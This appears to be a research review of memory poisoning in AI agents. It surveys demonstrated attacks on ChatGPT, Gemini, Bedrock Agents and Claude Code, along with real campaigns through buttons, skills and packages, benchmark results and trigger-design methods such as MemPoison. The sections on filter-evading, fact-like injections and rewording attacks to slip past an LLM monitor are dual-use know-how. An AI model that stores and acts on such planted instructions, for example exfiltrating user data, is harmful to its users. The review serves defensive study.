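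The "later phase" view describes many attacks well, and an agent that never stored anything on an untrusted source's instructions would be safe from them. But memory can also be poisoned without prompt injection. In an attack that Cisco demonstrated on Claude Code, a malicious software package altered the memory files, so the model didn't have to write anything. Gadgil and colleagues add that users can copy a harmful instruction into their own files along with a configuration they found online. In both cases, the poisoned memory then works the same way as if a prompt injection had put it there.

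How developers understand memory's role affects where they look for an attack. If they treat memory as a detail of prompt injection, they may test an agent for one session, see that it did nothing harmful, and conclude that the defence worked. In Li and colleagues' tests of harmful instructions sent through memory, 51.8% of runs ended with the agent having written to memory but done no harm. A company that responds to a blocked injection by closing the session could leave a similar memory entry in place. It would also need to check what the agent had saved and test whether a later session acts on it.

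Brodt and colleagues use the opposite classification but reach much the same practical conclusion, that defences are needed at every stage and not only against the initial injection. Checking the memory after the first session ends matters more than which classification is used.

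## Has this happened to real products and users?

Researchers have planted memories in ChatGPT, Gemini, Amazon's agent platform and Claude Code. Companies and criminals have also tried to plant them in ordinary users' agents. But as of December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of a user who lost money or data because of a planted memory.

### Demonstrations by researchers

#### ChatGPT, 2024

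Soon after ChatGPT's memory appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to add memories through outside content. An early post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, looked at doing this through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. For example, a website could contain text that made the model call its memory tool and save false information about the user. When Rehberger reported this in May 2024, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

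Rehberger then planted memories that did more than misinform. One of them, described in Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, stopped ChatGPT from working in later chats until the user found the entry and deleted it. Another stole data, and in June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a full demonstration of it on the macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how it worked:

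1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's text.
2. The text makes ChatGPT save an instruction to memory.
3. In every new conversation, the saved instruction enters the context, and ChatGPT adds an image to its answers. The image's address is on the attacker's server and includes what the user and ChatGPT have just written.
4. The app requests the image in order to display it, which delivers the conversation to the attacker. The image can be invisible.

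The leak through images was older than the memory feature. Rehberger had reported it in April 2023, and that December OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to load. The check ran in the user's app instead of on OpenAI's servers, and only the web version had it, so the iOS app stayed vulnerable. The macOS and Android apps later shipped without the check too. The memory feature then let an attacker use the leak across all of a user's conversations instead of just one.

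OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped attackers from using images to send data out of the app. According to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still make ChatGPT store whatever the attacker chose in memory, and the address check still let some information through.

Later work on ChatGPT suggests that blocking only the known ways for data to get out is a weak defense, because an instruction already in memory can become useful to an attacker again when somebody finds a new way out. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from users' memories. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the user shares a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file enter its memory. From then on, ChatGPT leaks sensitive data before answering each question.

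#### Gemini, 2025

Google had given Gemini some protection against this kind of attack. Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with delayed tool invocation, a technique that makes the model wait before using a tool.

Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red, demonstrates an attack in which the user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with a note that it should save certain facts if the user replies with a common word such as "yes", and a question that invites that reply. When the user answers, Gemini treats the save as the user's request. In the demonstration, Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old and thought the Earth was flat,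 and it gave the false age when Rehberger later asked.

The attack depends on an inattentive user, because the note was visible in the summary and Gemini displays a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory. Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024, more than a year after he first reported the delay technique. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low, but said its product team might still decide to fix it. Rehberger promised to amend his post if Google sent an update, and the post mentions no fix.

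Google had previously responded to an attack that used the same delay to steal data. According to Techzine, it restricted Gemini's ability to display links, which blocked the known route for sending data to the attacker, but took no further steps against the underlying problem. OpenAI made much the same choice. Blocking that route works less well against false memories, which can mislead a user without sending anything to the attacker.

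Nassi, Cohen and Yair argue that people often underestimate such attacks. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, covering five types of threat, including permanent memory poisoning. The attacks arrived through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Google's low likelihood rating fits these attacks less well than it fits Rehberger's, because an attacker who sends an invitation doesn't have to persuade anyone to upload a file.

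#### Amazon Bedrock Agents, October 2025

In both of Rehberger's attacks, the model saved a memory during the conversation. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, instead writes a summary when the session ends. A language model receives the whole conversation, including tool results, and extracts the user's goals and the agent's actions. In later sessions, the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

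Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a travel assistant's summariser in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The team built the assistant with Amazon's Nova Premier model and the default prompts. The user gave the assistant the attacker's link to a page about national parks, which had hidden text below the visible list.

The hidden text imitated the tags that mark where a conversation begins and ends, so the summariser treated part of the page as its own instructions. A made-up exchange after that part repeated the instructions. The hidden text had nothing to do with the user's question, so the assistant answered normally, and nothing in the visible conversation would have warned the user. But the summary contained the attacker's instructions, and in a later session the assistant used its web tool to send the user's conversation history to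 the attacker's server.

Unit 42 mentions no change that Amazon made to the product in response, and it agrees that the platform itself had no vulnerability. Amazon says developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock Guardrails, its optional safety filter, with the prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 ran the demonstration with Guardrails off, so the result shows what can happen when a developer turns on memory without the filter, but it doesn't test Amazon's claim. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells a product that competes with Guardrails. That is a reason to read its advice with some care, though not to doubt the demonstration.

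#### Claude Code

Cisco's attack on Claude Code, in which a software package altered the memory files directly, began with an ordinary request. The user asked the agent to set up a code repository. Claude noticed that some packages were missing and offered to install them, and the user approved. Packages from npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code, can run a script during installation. This script made three changes, according to Cisco:

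- It overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine.
- It changed the settings so that a hook ran before each of the user's prompts and added its output to Claude's context.
- It altered the user's command line so that starting Claude turned automatic memory back on, even if the user had disabled it.

The changes survived a restart and affected projects unrelated to the repository. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude did so every time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store an API key, which works like a password for a paid service, Claude recommended putting it in a source file that the project would share. It advised against the usual safer methods, offered to set up the files, and gave no warning.

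The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the start of MEMORY.md into the system prompt, together with the developer's own instructions. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. A Cisco researcher, writing for OWASP, called this the right fix for the attack path the team had found, and asked how many other tools still treat memory as trusted by default.

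The change lowers the authority of a poisoned file but doesn't prevent a script from writing to it. Anthropic considers this outside its responsibility. It fully trusts the user and any script that runs as the user, and expects users to check the packages they install. Anthropic has a good argument, since a hostile script with that much access could simply steal the API key. But Claude itself suggested the installation, and few users would think to inspect their agent's memory after removing a bad package.

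### Attempts found in use

#### Companies that asked assistants to remember them

In February 2026, Microsoft reported a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the summary request the user expected, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

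Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services. The links targeted several assistants, and the report lists the address formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Most of its examples are one polite sentence, but the most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. One company's web address was easy to confuse with a well-known site's, and another sold security products.

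All of the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. Many may have seen the buttons as ordinary marketing. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made buttons whose promoters describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Adding these buttons to a website takes little more effort than installing a plugin.

Microsoft counted prompts in links but did not show that any real user's memory had changed. It gives no figure for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. Its picture of a stored memory comes from a demonstration with a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. It also says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The count could be too low, since a review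 of email links would miss buttons that appear only on web pages.

It is also unclear how much such a memory would matter. In the June 2026 cross-session experiment, attempts to bias an agent's choice between options rarely succeeded, while attempts to plant false facts usually did. A note that a website is authoritative resembles both kinds of attack. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may extend that trust to comments strangers leave there.

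Unlike the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, these prompts arrive in the user's own input field when the user clicks a button, so a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content would treat them as the user's own. Microsoft says that Copilot has several protections, including filters for known injection patterns, and that in multiple cases the company could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It advises users to check where a link leads before clicking and to delete memories they don't recognise. Companies can search their email for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember", and some can also see which employees clicked.

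#### Add-on skills

Criminals have attacked agents more directly, through the skills that users download for them. Many of these skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw, which is a personal agent that runs on the user's machine. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and nobody reviewed the skills for security.

Between 27 and 29 January 2026, attackers used ClawHub to distribute malware that steals passwords, wallet keys and other credentials. The security company Snyk linked 335 skills to a single server, and reported that the attackers also targeted SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, two files in which OpenClaw keeps its standing guidance and memories. ClawHub then let users report skills and automatically hid any with at least three reports. By then, thousands of users may have installed the malicious code, but Snyk doesn't say how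 many did or whether anyone's memory files changed.

A week later, Snyk (2026) published ToxicSkills, a scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second site, skills.sh. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious. The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the report's headline are all the skills with any kind of security flaw, including careless handling of passwords. All 76 malicious skills contained harmful code, and 91% also used prompt injection, for example to persuade the agent to ignore security warnings. Eight were still available when Snyk published the report.

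Snyk tells users to check their memory files for unauthorised changes, because a malicious skill can alter them to keep its influence. It doesn't count how many of the 76 tried to do this. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, including wake-up-skill, which fills the agent's memory with the attacker's content. The proportion is again 1.9%, but this isn't independent confirmation, since some of the same publishers appear in both audits.

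#### TrapDoor, May 2026

The clearest criminal attempt to use memory files is TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket reported in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers published more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, to the main public libraries for JavaScript, Python and Rust. The packages posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers, and stole passwords, wallets and access keys. Socket dated the first activity to 22 May, while Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* dates it to 19 May.

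Several of the JavaScript packages also left instruction files for coding agents, CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and .cursorrules for the code editor Cursor. The files contained instructions to run a "security scan" that would find the developer's secrets and send them to the attackers. AI Now Institute researchers used a similar disguise in their attack on geopy. According to Phoenix Security, the packages' attackers hid the instructions with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, so a developer who opened the file might see nothing wrong.

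The attackers also tried to reach people who hadn't installed any of their packages. They proposed changes containing such files to well-known open-source projects, including LangChain and Langflow, which developers use to build agents. If a maintainer had accepted one of these changes, the file could have reached everyone who downloaded the project and opened it with a coding agent. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether this would work. The Hacker News doesn't report that any project accepted the files, or that Anthropic or Cursor changed anything in response.

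### Confirmed harm

To confirm harm from a planted memory, an investigator would need to find the stored entry, trace it to an outsider, and show that it caused a loss in a later session. None of the cases above includes all three pieces of evidence, except in researchers' own tests. Microsoft has the outsiders' prompts but no stored entries from real users. In the campaigns against developers, the attackers clearly meant to steal, but no one has publicly linked a victim to a poisoned memory file.

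The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists TrapDoor in its incident monitor. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026) says that the campaign caused "significant harm to developer security". But the monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, and press reports of Socket's findings name no victims. Even if a theft were proven, an investigator would have to work out whether the malware or the agent had sent the credentials, because TrapDoor's packages could steal them by themselves.

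Press coverage from later in 2026 still describes memory poisoning more as a threat than as a series of losses. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) also described memory poisoning as something researchers are warning about.

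The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. A person who buys the wrong software because of an assistant's biased recommendation may never suspect the assistant, and a company that does suspect it may no longer have the logs. But harm may be rare so far, because many criminals don't need to tamper with an agent's memory. An attacker whose package already runs on a developer's machine can steal the passwords without waiting for an agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

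## How does a stranger's text become a memory?

An agent can read a planted sentence and lose it when the session ends. According to *Zombie Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that update their own memory, the infection succeeds only if the memory system saves the text to long-term storage. Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways this can happen, based on what triggers the write and what determines its content. They also identify nine weaknesses that outsiders can exploit: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding system.

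The assumed attacker can put text in web pages, documents, emails and tool results, but can't edit the memory, write as the user or find out which model the agent runs. This assumption excludes cases like Cisco's attack on Claude Code, where a script changed the memory files.

### Four ways agents write memories

#### On an explicit instruction

In the simplest case, something in the context tells the agent to remember a piece of information. The instruction triggers the write and supplies the content, and the agent doesn't judge whether the content is worth keeping. A user who says "remember that I'm allergic to nuts" wants this behavior. But because the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, a similar sentence on a web page can have the same effect. Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini both worked this way.

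Two weaknesses in the system around the model make this easier, and they also affect standing policies and summaries. All sources share one context, so any of them can influence what the agent saves. The system also usually saves the entries the model chooses without checking them. Hermes is now a partial exception. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, its harness scans new entries for signs of injection or credential theft and blocks any that contain invisible characters. A scan for suspicious patterns would probably miss a false statement that looks ordinary.

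#### Under a standing policy

Many agents also save information without being asked. Their system prompt contains a general policy, such as saving anything relevant or important. Anything the agent reads during a task can trigger a write to memory, and the model decides whether the information fits the policy and how to word the entry.

Hermes has a broad policy of this kind. Nous Research's list of what Hermes should save without being asked includes preferences, facts about the user's computer, corrections, project conventions and completed work. By default, Hermes saves memories without asking for approval, and a background review after its turn can save more.

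An outsider therefore only needs to write something that the policy seems to cover, without giving a command. Dash and colleagues blame the policy's vagueness, which leaves the model to decide its limits, and the model's inability to reliably tell which source in its context a statement came from. The false preference in the invoice email could enter memory this way. A stricter policy would help, but an agent that never saved anything from emails would also miss real deadlines and changes of address.

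#### When a long history is summarised

Compaction, the step in which a model summarises the conversation, can also write to memory. The write happens when the conversation reaches the context limit or the session ends, and its content depends on the summarising prompt and the model. These prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so the model keeps whatever seems important. An outsider can also influence the timing, because a long document uses up context. If that document contains the planted statement, the statement is part of the text the model summarises.

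OpenClaw also writes to memory at this point. According to its *Memory overview*, the harness runs a silent turn before each compaction to remind the agent to save important context to a file. This turn is on by default, and its messages don't appear in the user's conversation.

Dabirsiaghi (2026) found a more mechanical flaw in how coding agents prepare their summaries, described in *Compaction Laundering*. Five of the nine harnesses tested (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) first flatten the conversation into one long string, with a text label before each message to show its source. These harnesses don't neutralise labels that appear inside a web page or file, so an attacker can write a line that starts with the user's label and, after flattening, looks just like a real user message. Because the summariser's job is to record what the user asked for, it can include the attacker's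 line without making a mistake.

The planted line was a false approval to run a command. With the five flattening harnesses, it entered the summary as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs. The attack failed in all 60 runs with Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue, which keep each message's role in a separate data field. In a separate test with pi's prompt, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the forged label and 6% without it.

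An agent can lose track of a text's source because of its code rather than its model. A flattening harness discards the source before the summarising model sees the text, so a better model couldn't recover it. Developers can fix this flaw with ordinary programming, but they can't solve the general problem of separating instructions from data that way.

Agents didn't always act on a false approval in the summary. With a history of about 26,000 tokens, an agent working from pi's summary ran the attacker's command in all five runs, but with 263,000 tokens it did so in only two of five. A genuine approval from the user gave the same results at both lengths, so the agent was not detecting the forgery. It was more cautious about the command when the approval was one line in a detailed summary. Dabirsiaghi studied summaries that carry a long session forward, not a separate memory store, but an agent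 that saves memories from such a summary could presumably store the false approval too.

Compaction can also undo a defence that worked earlier in the session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines systems that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. It reports that when a small model wrote the summaries, injections that the defence Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards about as often as they did against an undefended agent.

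#### When a completed task becomes a procedure

When an agent writes a skill on its own initiative, the way the task unfolds triggers the write, and the agent decides which steps to record. If the user asks for the skill, Dash and colleagues instead count the trigger as an explicit instruction.

Here an outsider has to get an extra step into a task that the agent then completes, for instance through a setup guide. The agent saves the whole sequence as a new skill, and nothing inspects the skill before it takes effect. Hermes can also revise its skills after using them, which could make the extra step harder to remove. If the step runs without an error, the agent treats it as validated and builds later revisions around it. Other steps may come to depend on its output, so removing it could break the routine.

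The damage may also spread beyond one skill. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent reuses a procedure, that procedure can become part of the evidence it uses to learn the next one.

### Six attack classes

Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses. As a harmless example, suppose a paper company wants an office's agent to print reports on green paper.

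| Attack class | Way into memory | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Explicit instruction | A web page asks AI assistants to remember that the user prefers green paper. |
| Conditional command insertion | Explicit instruction | A document asks the agent to save this preference if the user's next reply is "yes". |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Summary | A long brochure repeats in different words that reports belong on green paper. |
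| Policy-conformant fact injection | Standing policy | An office guide states that the company prints its reports on green paper. |
| False precedent insertion | Standing policy | A file describes an earlier report that someone supposedly printed on green paper with good results. |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Completed task | The printing instructions include a step to select green paper, and the agent saves the routine. |

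The first three are strong-signal attacks, whose text contains a pattern a classifier could find, such as "remember", "from now on", a condition or conspicuous repetition. The other three are weak-signal attacks, which look like ordinary information. A filter could reject the false office guide only if it had information about what paper the company really uses. Each of the four injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught fewer of these fact-like attacks than the command-like ones.

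The distinction is useful but not sharp. The paper lists "the user requires" as a command-like pattern but also uses the phrase in one of its examples of a fact-like attack. An agent can save a sentence about what the user wants as a fact, then treat it as an instruction when reading it later.

### Results on MPBench

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure these attacks. It has 3,240 cases, with 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other classes. The tasks involve files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack, scripts and skills. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with each agent's default prompts and memory settings. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

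In each case, the agent receives an ordinary request and processes text that contains the attack. After the session, a language model judge checks whether the memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then opens with a question on a related subject, and the judge checks whether the agent's response or action reflects the planted instruction. The "influenced" columns below count only cases where the instruction was saved to memory, and they measure retrieval and use together.

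| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced | Hermes: stored | Hermes: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
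| Planted step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the products gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way, so its averages cover five classes and Hermes's cover six. Without the skill attacks, Hermes's averages would be slightly higher, at 68% and 65%.

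Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, which matters most for text that contains no command. Hermes stored plausible false facts almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. According to the paper, OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Both of Hermes's design choices also help an agent on long tasks by making it less likely to lose information it will need.

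This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either choice, and the products' documentation complicates it. According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent loaded its main memory file at the start of every direct-message session, along with notes from that day and the day before. How likely an entry was to reappear in a later session may therefore have depended on which file it was in.

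The paper also says that Hermes compacts its memory at 2,200 characters and that adversarial text reaches this threshold easily. Nous Research now describes that number as a size limit on one memory file, which the harness doesn't compact automatically. When the file is full, the agent has to shorten or remove entries itself. That process might also favour repeated claims, but it differs from summarising a conversation.

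On Hermes, command-like attacks that the agent had stored influenced a later session 70% to 93% of the time, compared with 35% to 62% for stored fact-like attacks. In the June 2026 cross-session experiment, false facts succeeded more often than attempts to change actions. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because that experiment grouped attacks by the attacker's goal, while MPBench groups them mainly by wording, and a command to remember something can also plant a false fact.

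On OpenClaw, the conditional command had by far the highest rate of successful memory writes, nearly four times that of the explicit command. The user's "yes" may make the write look authorised, as it did in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.

The rates could be quite different in practice. The researchers tested only one model, and the question in the second session was always related to the planted entry, which made retrieval more likely. For email, Slack and web browsing, the attacker's text arrived in a labelled block beside the user's request instead of through a tool, and the agent had instructions to treat that block as untrusted. The warning could have made the agent more careful than usual, but text supplied with the request may also get more attention than a line on a long web page.

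According to OpenClaw's *memory architecture*, OpenClaw now records whether each memory came from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, so the MPBench figures may not describe the current version.

### Memory systems that select what to keep

Systems such as Mem0 extract facts from a conversation and reword them, which could remove planted text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this with Mem0, A-MEM and LangMem, the memory component of a popular toolkit for building agents. They gave each system 2,000 ordinary memories, then planted one more in a single turn of conversation. The attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase in a later question that makes the system retrieve the planted memory.

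Selection weakened older attacks. AgentPoison, which attaches a trigger to a false statement, succeeded 72% of the time against a personal assistant that stored text word for word, but only 2% of the time with Mem0. The memory systems sometimes dropped the trigger as irrelevant, saved it separately from the false statement, or reworded it so that it no longer worked.

MemPoison, the researchers' own attack, addresses each of these problems:

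- It links the trigger and the false statement in one meaningful sentence, so the system tends to keep them together.
- It makes the trigger resemble a name, because models usually copy names unchanged.
- It chooses a trigger that gives texts containing it similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary memories, so a question with the trigger retrieves the planted entry.

A harmless version might mention a "Verdane method" of printing that uses green paper. A memory system would probably store the invented name and the description together, so a later question about the Verdane method would retrieve both.

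MemPoison succeeded end to end 77% to 95% of the time across the three memory systems and three kinds of agent (personal, medical and financial). The agents still answered ordinary questions about as accurately as before. When Wang and colleagues removed the linking sentence in their tests on Mem0, the success rate fell to zero, though Mem0 still stored the attack about half the time.

They also attacked Hermes, succeeding every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. In Hermes, the same model decides what to save and later answers the user, and Opus 4.6 stored the planted text in only 20% of attempts. In another test, where a separate memory system did the writing and Opus 4.6 only answered, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, so the model was much better at keeping the text out of memory than at ignoring it once it was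 there.

That result may not carry over to every kind of planted memory. The attack on Hermes used a malicious medical recommendation, which a model may detect more easily than a false preference about invoices. The researchers also planted it through the chat, as if it were the user's own preference, rather than through a page the agent fetched. Planting a memory through chat is realistic for a shared workplace assistant, where a message from one colleague can enter a memory that affects everyone. Someone who can only publish a web page would also have to get the agent to save text from the page.

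### Instructions split across many sessions

An attacker can also divide an instruction into parts that look harmless on their own. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studies this within a single context, where the agent reads two fragments and a cue to combine them. The paper defines the attack so that neither the fragments nor the cue may contain the whole instruction. With persistent memory, the parts can arrive weeks apart. One document might say that reports must follow the office style guide, and a later one that the style guide requires green paper. An agent that remembers both could combine them and use green paper for its reports.

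*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a language model can detect attacks spread over several sessions. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 synthetic attacks mixed with ordinary work, and 28 cases with no attack. It tests only detection, not whether an agent would store the parts of an attack or act on them.

At first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected all 26 attacks by reading one session at a time and flagging those that broke the agent's rules. Claude Opus 4.7 then reworded the user's messages in the flagged sessions, with up to six attempts per session. It had to preserve concrete details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. After the rewording, Sonnet detected only 14 of the attacks and flagged no sessions in the other 12.

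Giving Sonnet all the sessions together didn't solve the problem. It detected 23 attacks before the rewording and 13 afterwards. Those 13 included only five of the 12 it had missed when reading sessions separately. The logs took up less than 15% of its context window, so it had room to read everything. Azarafrooz suggests that the ordinary messages diluted the evidence and the rewording made the harmful steps look like authorised work.

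Sonnet did better when a separate program first selected up to 50 of the most unusual messages, detecting 19 of the 26 reworded attacks. It wrongly flagged three of the 14 harmless cases designed to resemble attacks, compared with seven when it read the full log and nine when it read one session at a time. The exact differences are uncertain because the test used so few cases and only Claude models.

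## How often does one document or email cause harm in a later session?

In 2026, three research groups measured how often a single document, email or tool result controlled by an attacker led an agent to save malicious text to memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Attacks on most models succeeded more than half the time when the text was automatically optimised and the later request was on a related subject. Success rates were often close to zero when the request was unrelated or the attack was a well-known one written by hand.

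### One passage in 700 documents

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find a passage that an attacker could reuse across many documents and false memories. They added this passage to news articles, legal filings, code, financial transcripts and other material from 15 sources. Each of their 700 test cases paired one document with one false memory about the user. In 500 cases, the attacker wanted to influence what the assistant says, such as which brand it recommends. In the other 200, the attacker wanted the assistant to take an action, such as uploading the user's exported files to a particular address.

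The user asked an ordinary question about the document. The researchers counted a write as successful only if the stored entry kept the attacker's meaning. For the later session, they tested behavioural goals in conversations of three to six turns and actions in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

The table shows results for models that save memories themselves with a tool, as ChatGPT does. The "used" columns give the share of later sessions in which a planted memory already in the context influenced the model. Both these and the end-to-end columns cover only user requests related to the planted memory.

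| Model | Stored: behaviour | Stored: action | Used: behaviour | Used: action | End to end: behaviour | End to end: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
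| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% | not given | not given |

Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to plant a memory in, especially one that called for an action. But it was no better than the GPT models at ignoring a false preference once that preference was in its context.

The researchers also tested a separate memory manager like Mem0's. Write success was lower for every model, ranging from 13.6% to 86.4% for behavioural goals and from 5.5% to 82.5% for actions. The attack has to get past two models here, since the assistant must include the planted claim in its reply and the manager must then select it for storage.

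When Sonnet saved nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction, in 41.9% of such cases for behavioural goals and 61.2% for actions. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the planted text. In one run, GPT-5.5 identified the attack in its private reasoning and then gave a normal answer with no warning. Not saving the instruction protects the memory, but without a warning the user doesn't find out that the document is hostile and may give it to another agent.

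### Related and unrelated requests

In the main retrieval test, a small language model chose which stored entries to pass to the assistant. It returned the planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, the rate was 3% to 8% for behavioural goals and 13% to 18% for actions.

Relevance mattered just as much at the next stage, when the planted memory was already in the model's context. Models used it in at most 6% of unrelated conversations and 17% of unrelated agent tasks. End to end, attacks followed by an unrelated request succeeded at most 1% of the time for behavioural goals and at most 5% for actions. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that a planted memory works when it resembles useful context. For example, a false note about the user's diet is relevant to a request for dinner ideas but not to repairing a spreadsheet.

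An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how often the user raises the subject the attack targets. If one session in twenty involves invoices, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the next fifty will. A low success rate on unrelated requests offers little protection if the attack targets something the user does every month.

Instructions to steal private data were among the hardest to get into memory. But once they were stored, each of the six models carried them out more often than any other kind of action, in 44% to 67% of sessions, even though half of all the test sessions were on unrelated subjects. The pattern was much the same for false personal attributes, such as an invented health condition.

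Agents acted on the planted memory in 27 of 30 server administration sessions but only 5 of 54 social media management sessions. Server work already consists of commands and file transfers, so a planted one may not stand out.

### Why multiplying the stages gives the wrong answer

For Sonnet 4.6 and behavioural goals, the main results give write success of 64.2%, a retrieval rate of 91% and a use rate of 69%. Multiplied together, they suggest that the attack should succeed end to end about 40% of the time:

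0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40

The appendix to *Hidden in Memory* instead gives 52.0%. It follows the same 100 cases through all three stages. Sonnet stored the false memory in 72 cases, the retriever returned it in 63 of those, and Sonnet used it in 52 of those:

0.72 × 0.875 × 0.825 ≈ 0.52

Most of the difference comes from the use rate. The 69% figure covers all 100 planted memories, including those that Sonnet would have refused to store. Among memories that it did store and later received, the rate was 82.5%. Claims plausible enough for Sonnet to save were apparently also more likely to influence it later, and simply multiplying the rates doesn't account for that connection.

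The higher write rate, 72% against 64.2%, accounts for the rest. Part of this difference may be chance, since the 100 cases are a sample from 500. But the paper's two sets of figures also differ for actions, where both cover the same 200 goals. GPT-5.4 stored 97.0% of them in the main results and 80% in the appendix. Perhaps the appendix used a different version of the attack. With only 100 cases, the 52.0% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of "around half".

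The researchers also didn't run each attack from start to finish. They tested the stages separately and combined the results case by case.

### Checks on live products

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of four assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini.

The researchers chose only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so 24 successes out of 25 on Claude doesn't mean that 96% of attempts would succeed there. They wanted to see whether the laboratory set-up resembled the real products, and for three of the four it evidently did. Gemini was less consistent. It sometimes replied that it couldn't form memories although the feature was on, and sometimes reported saving a memory that the researchers couldn't find.

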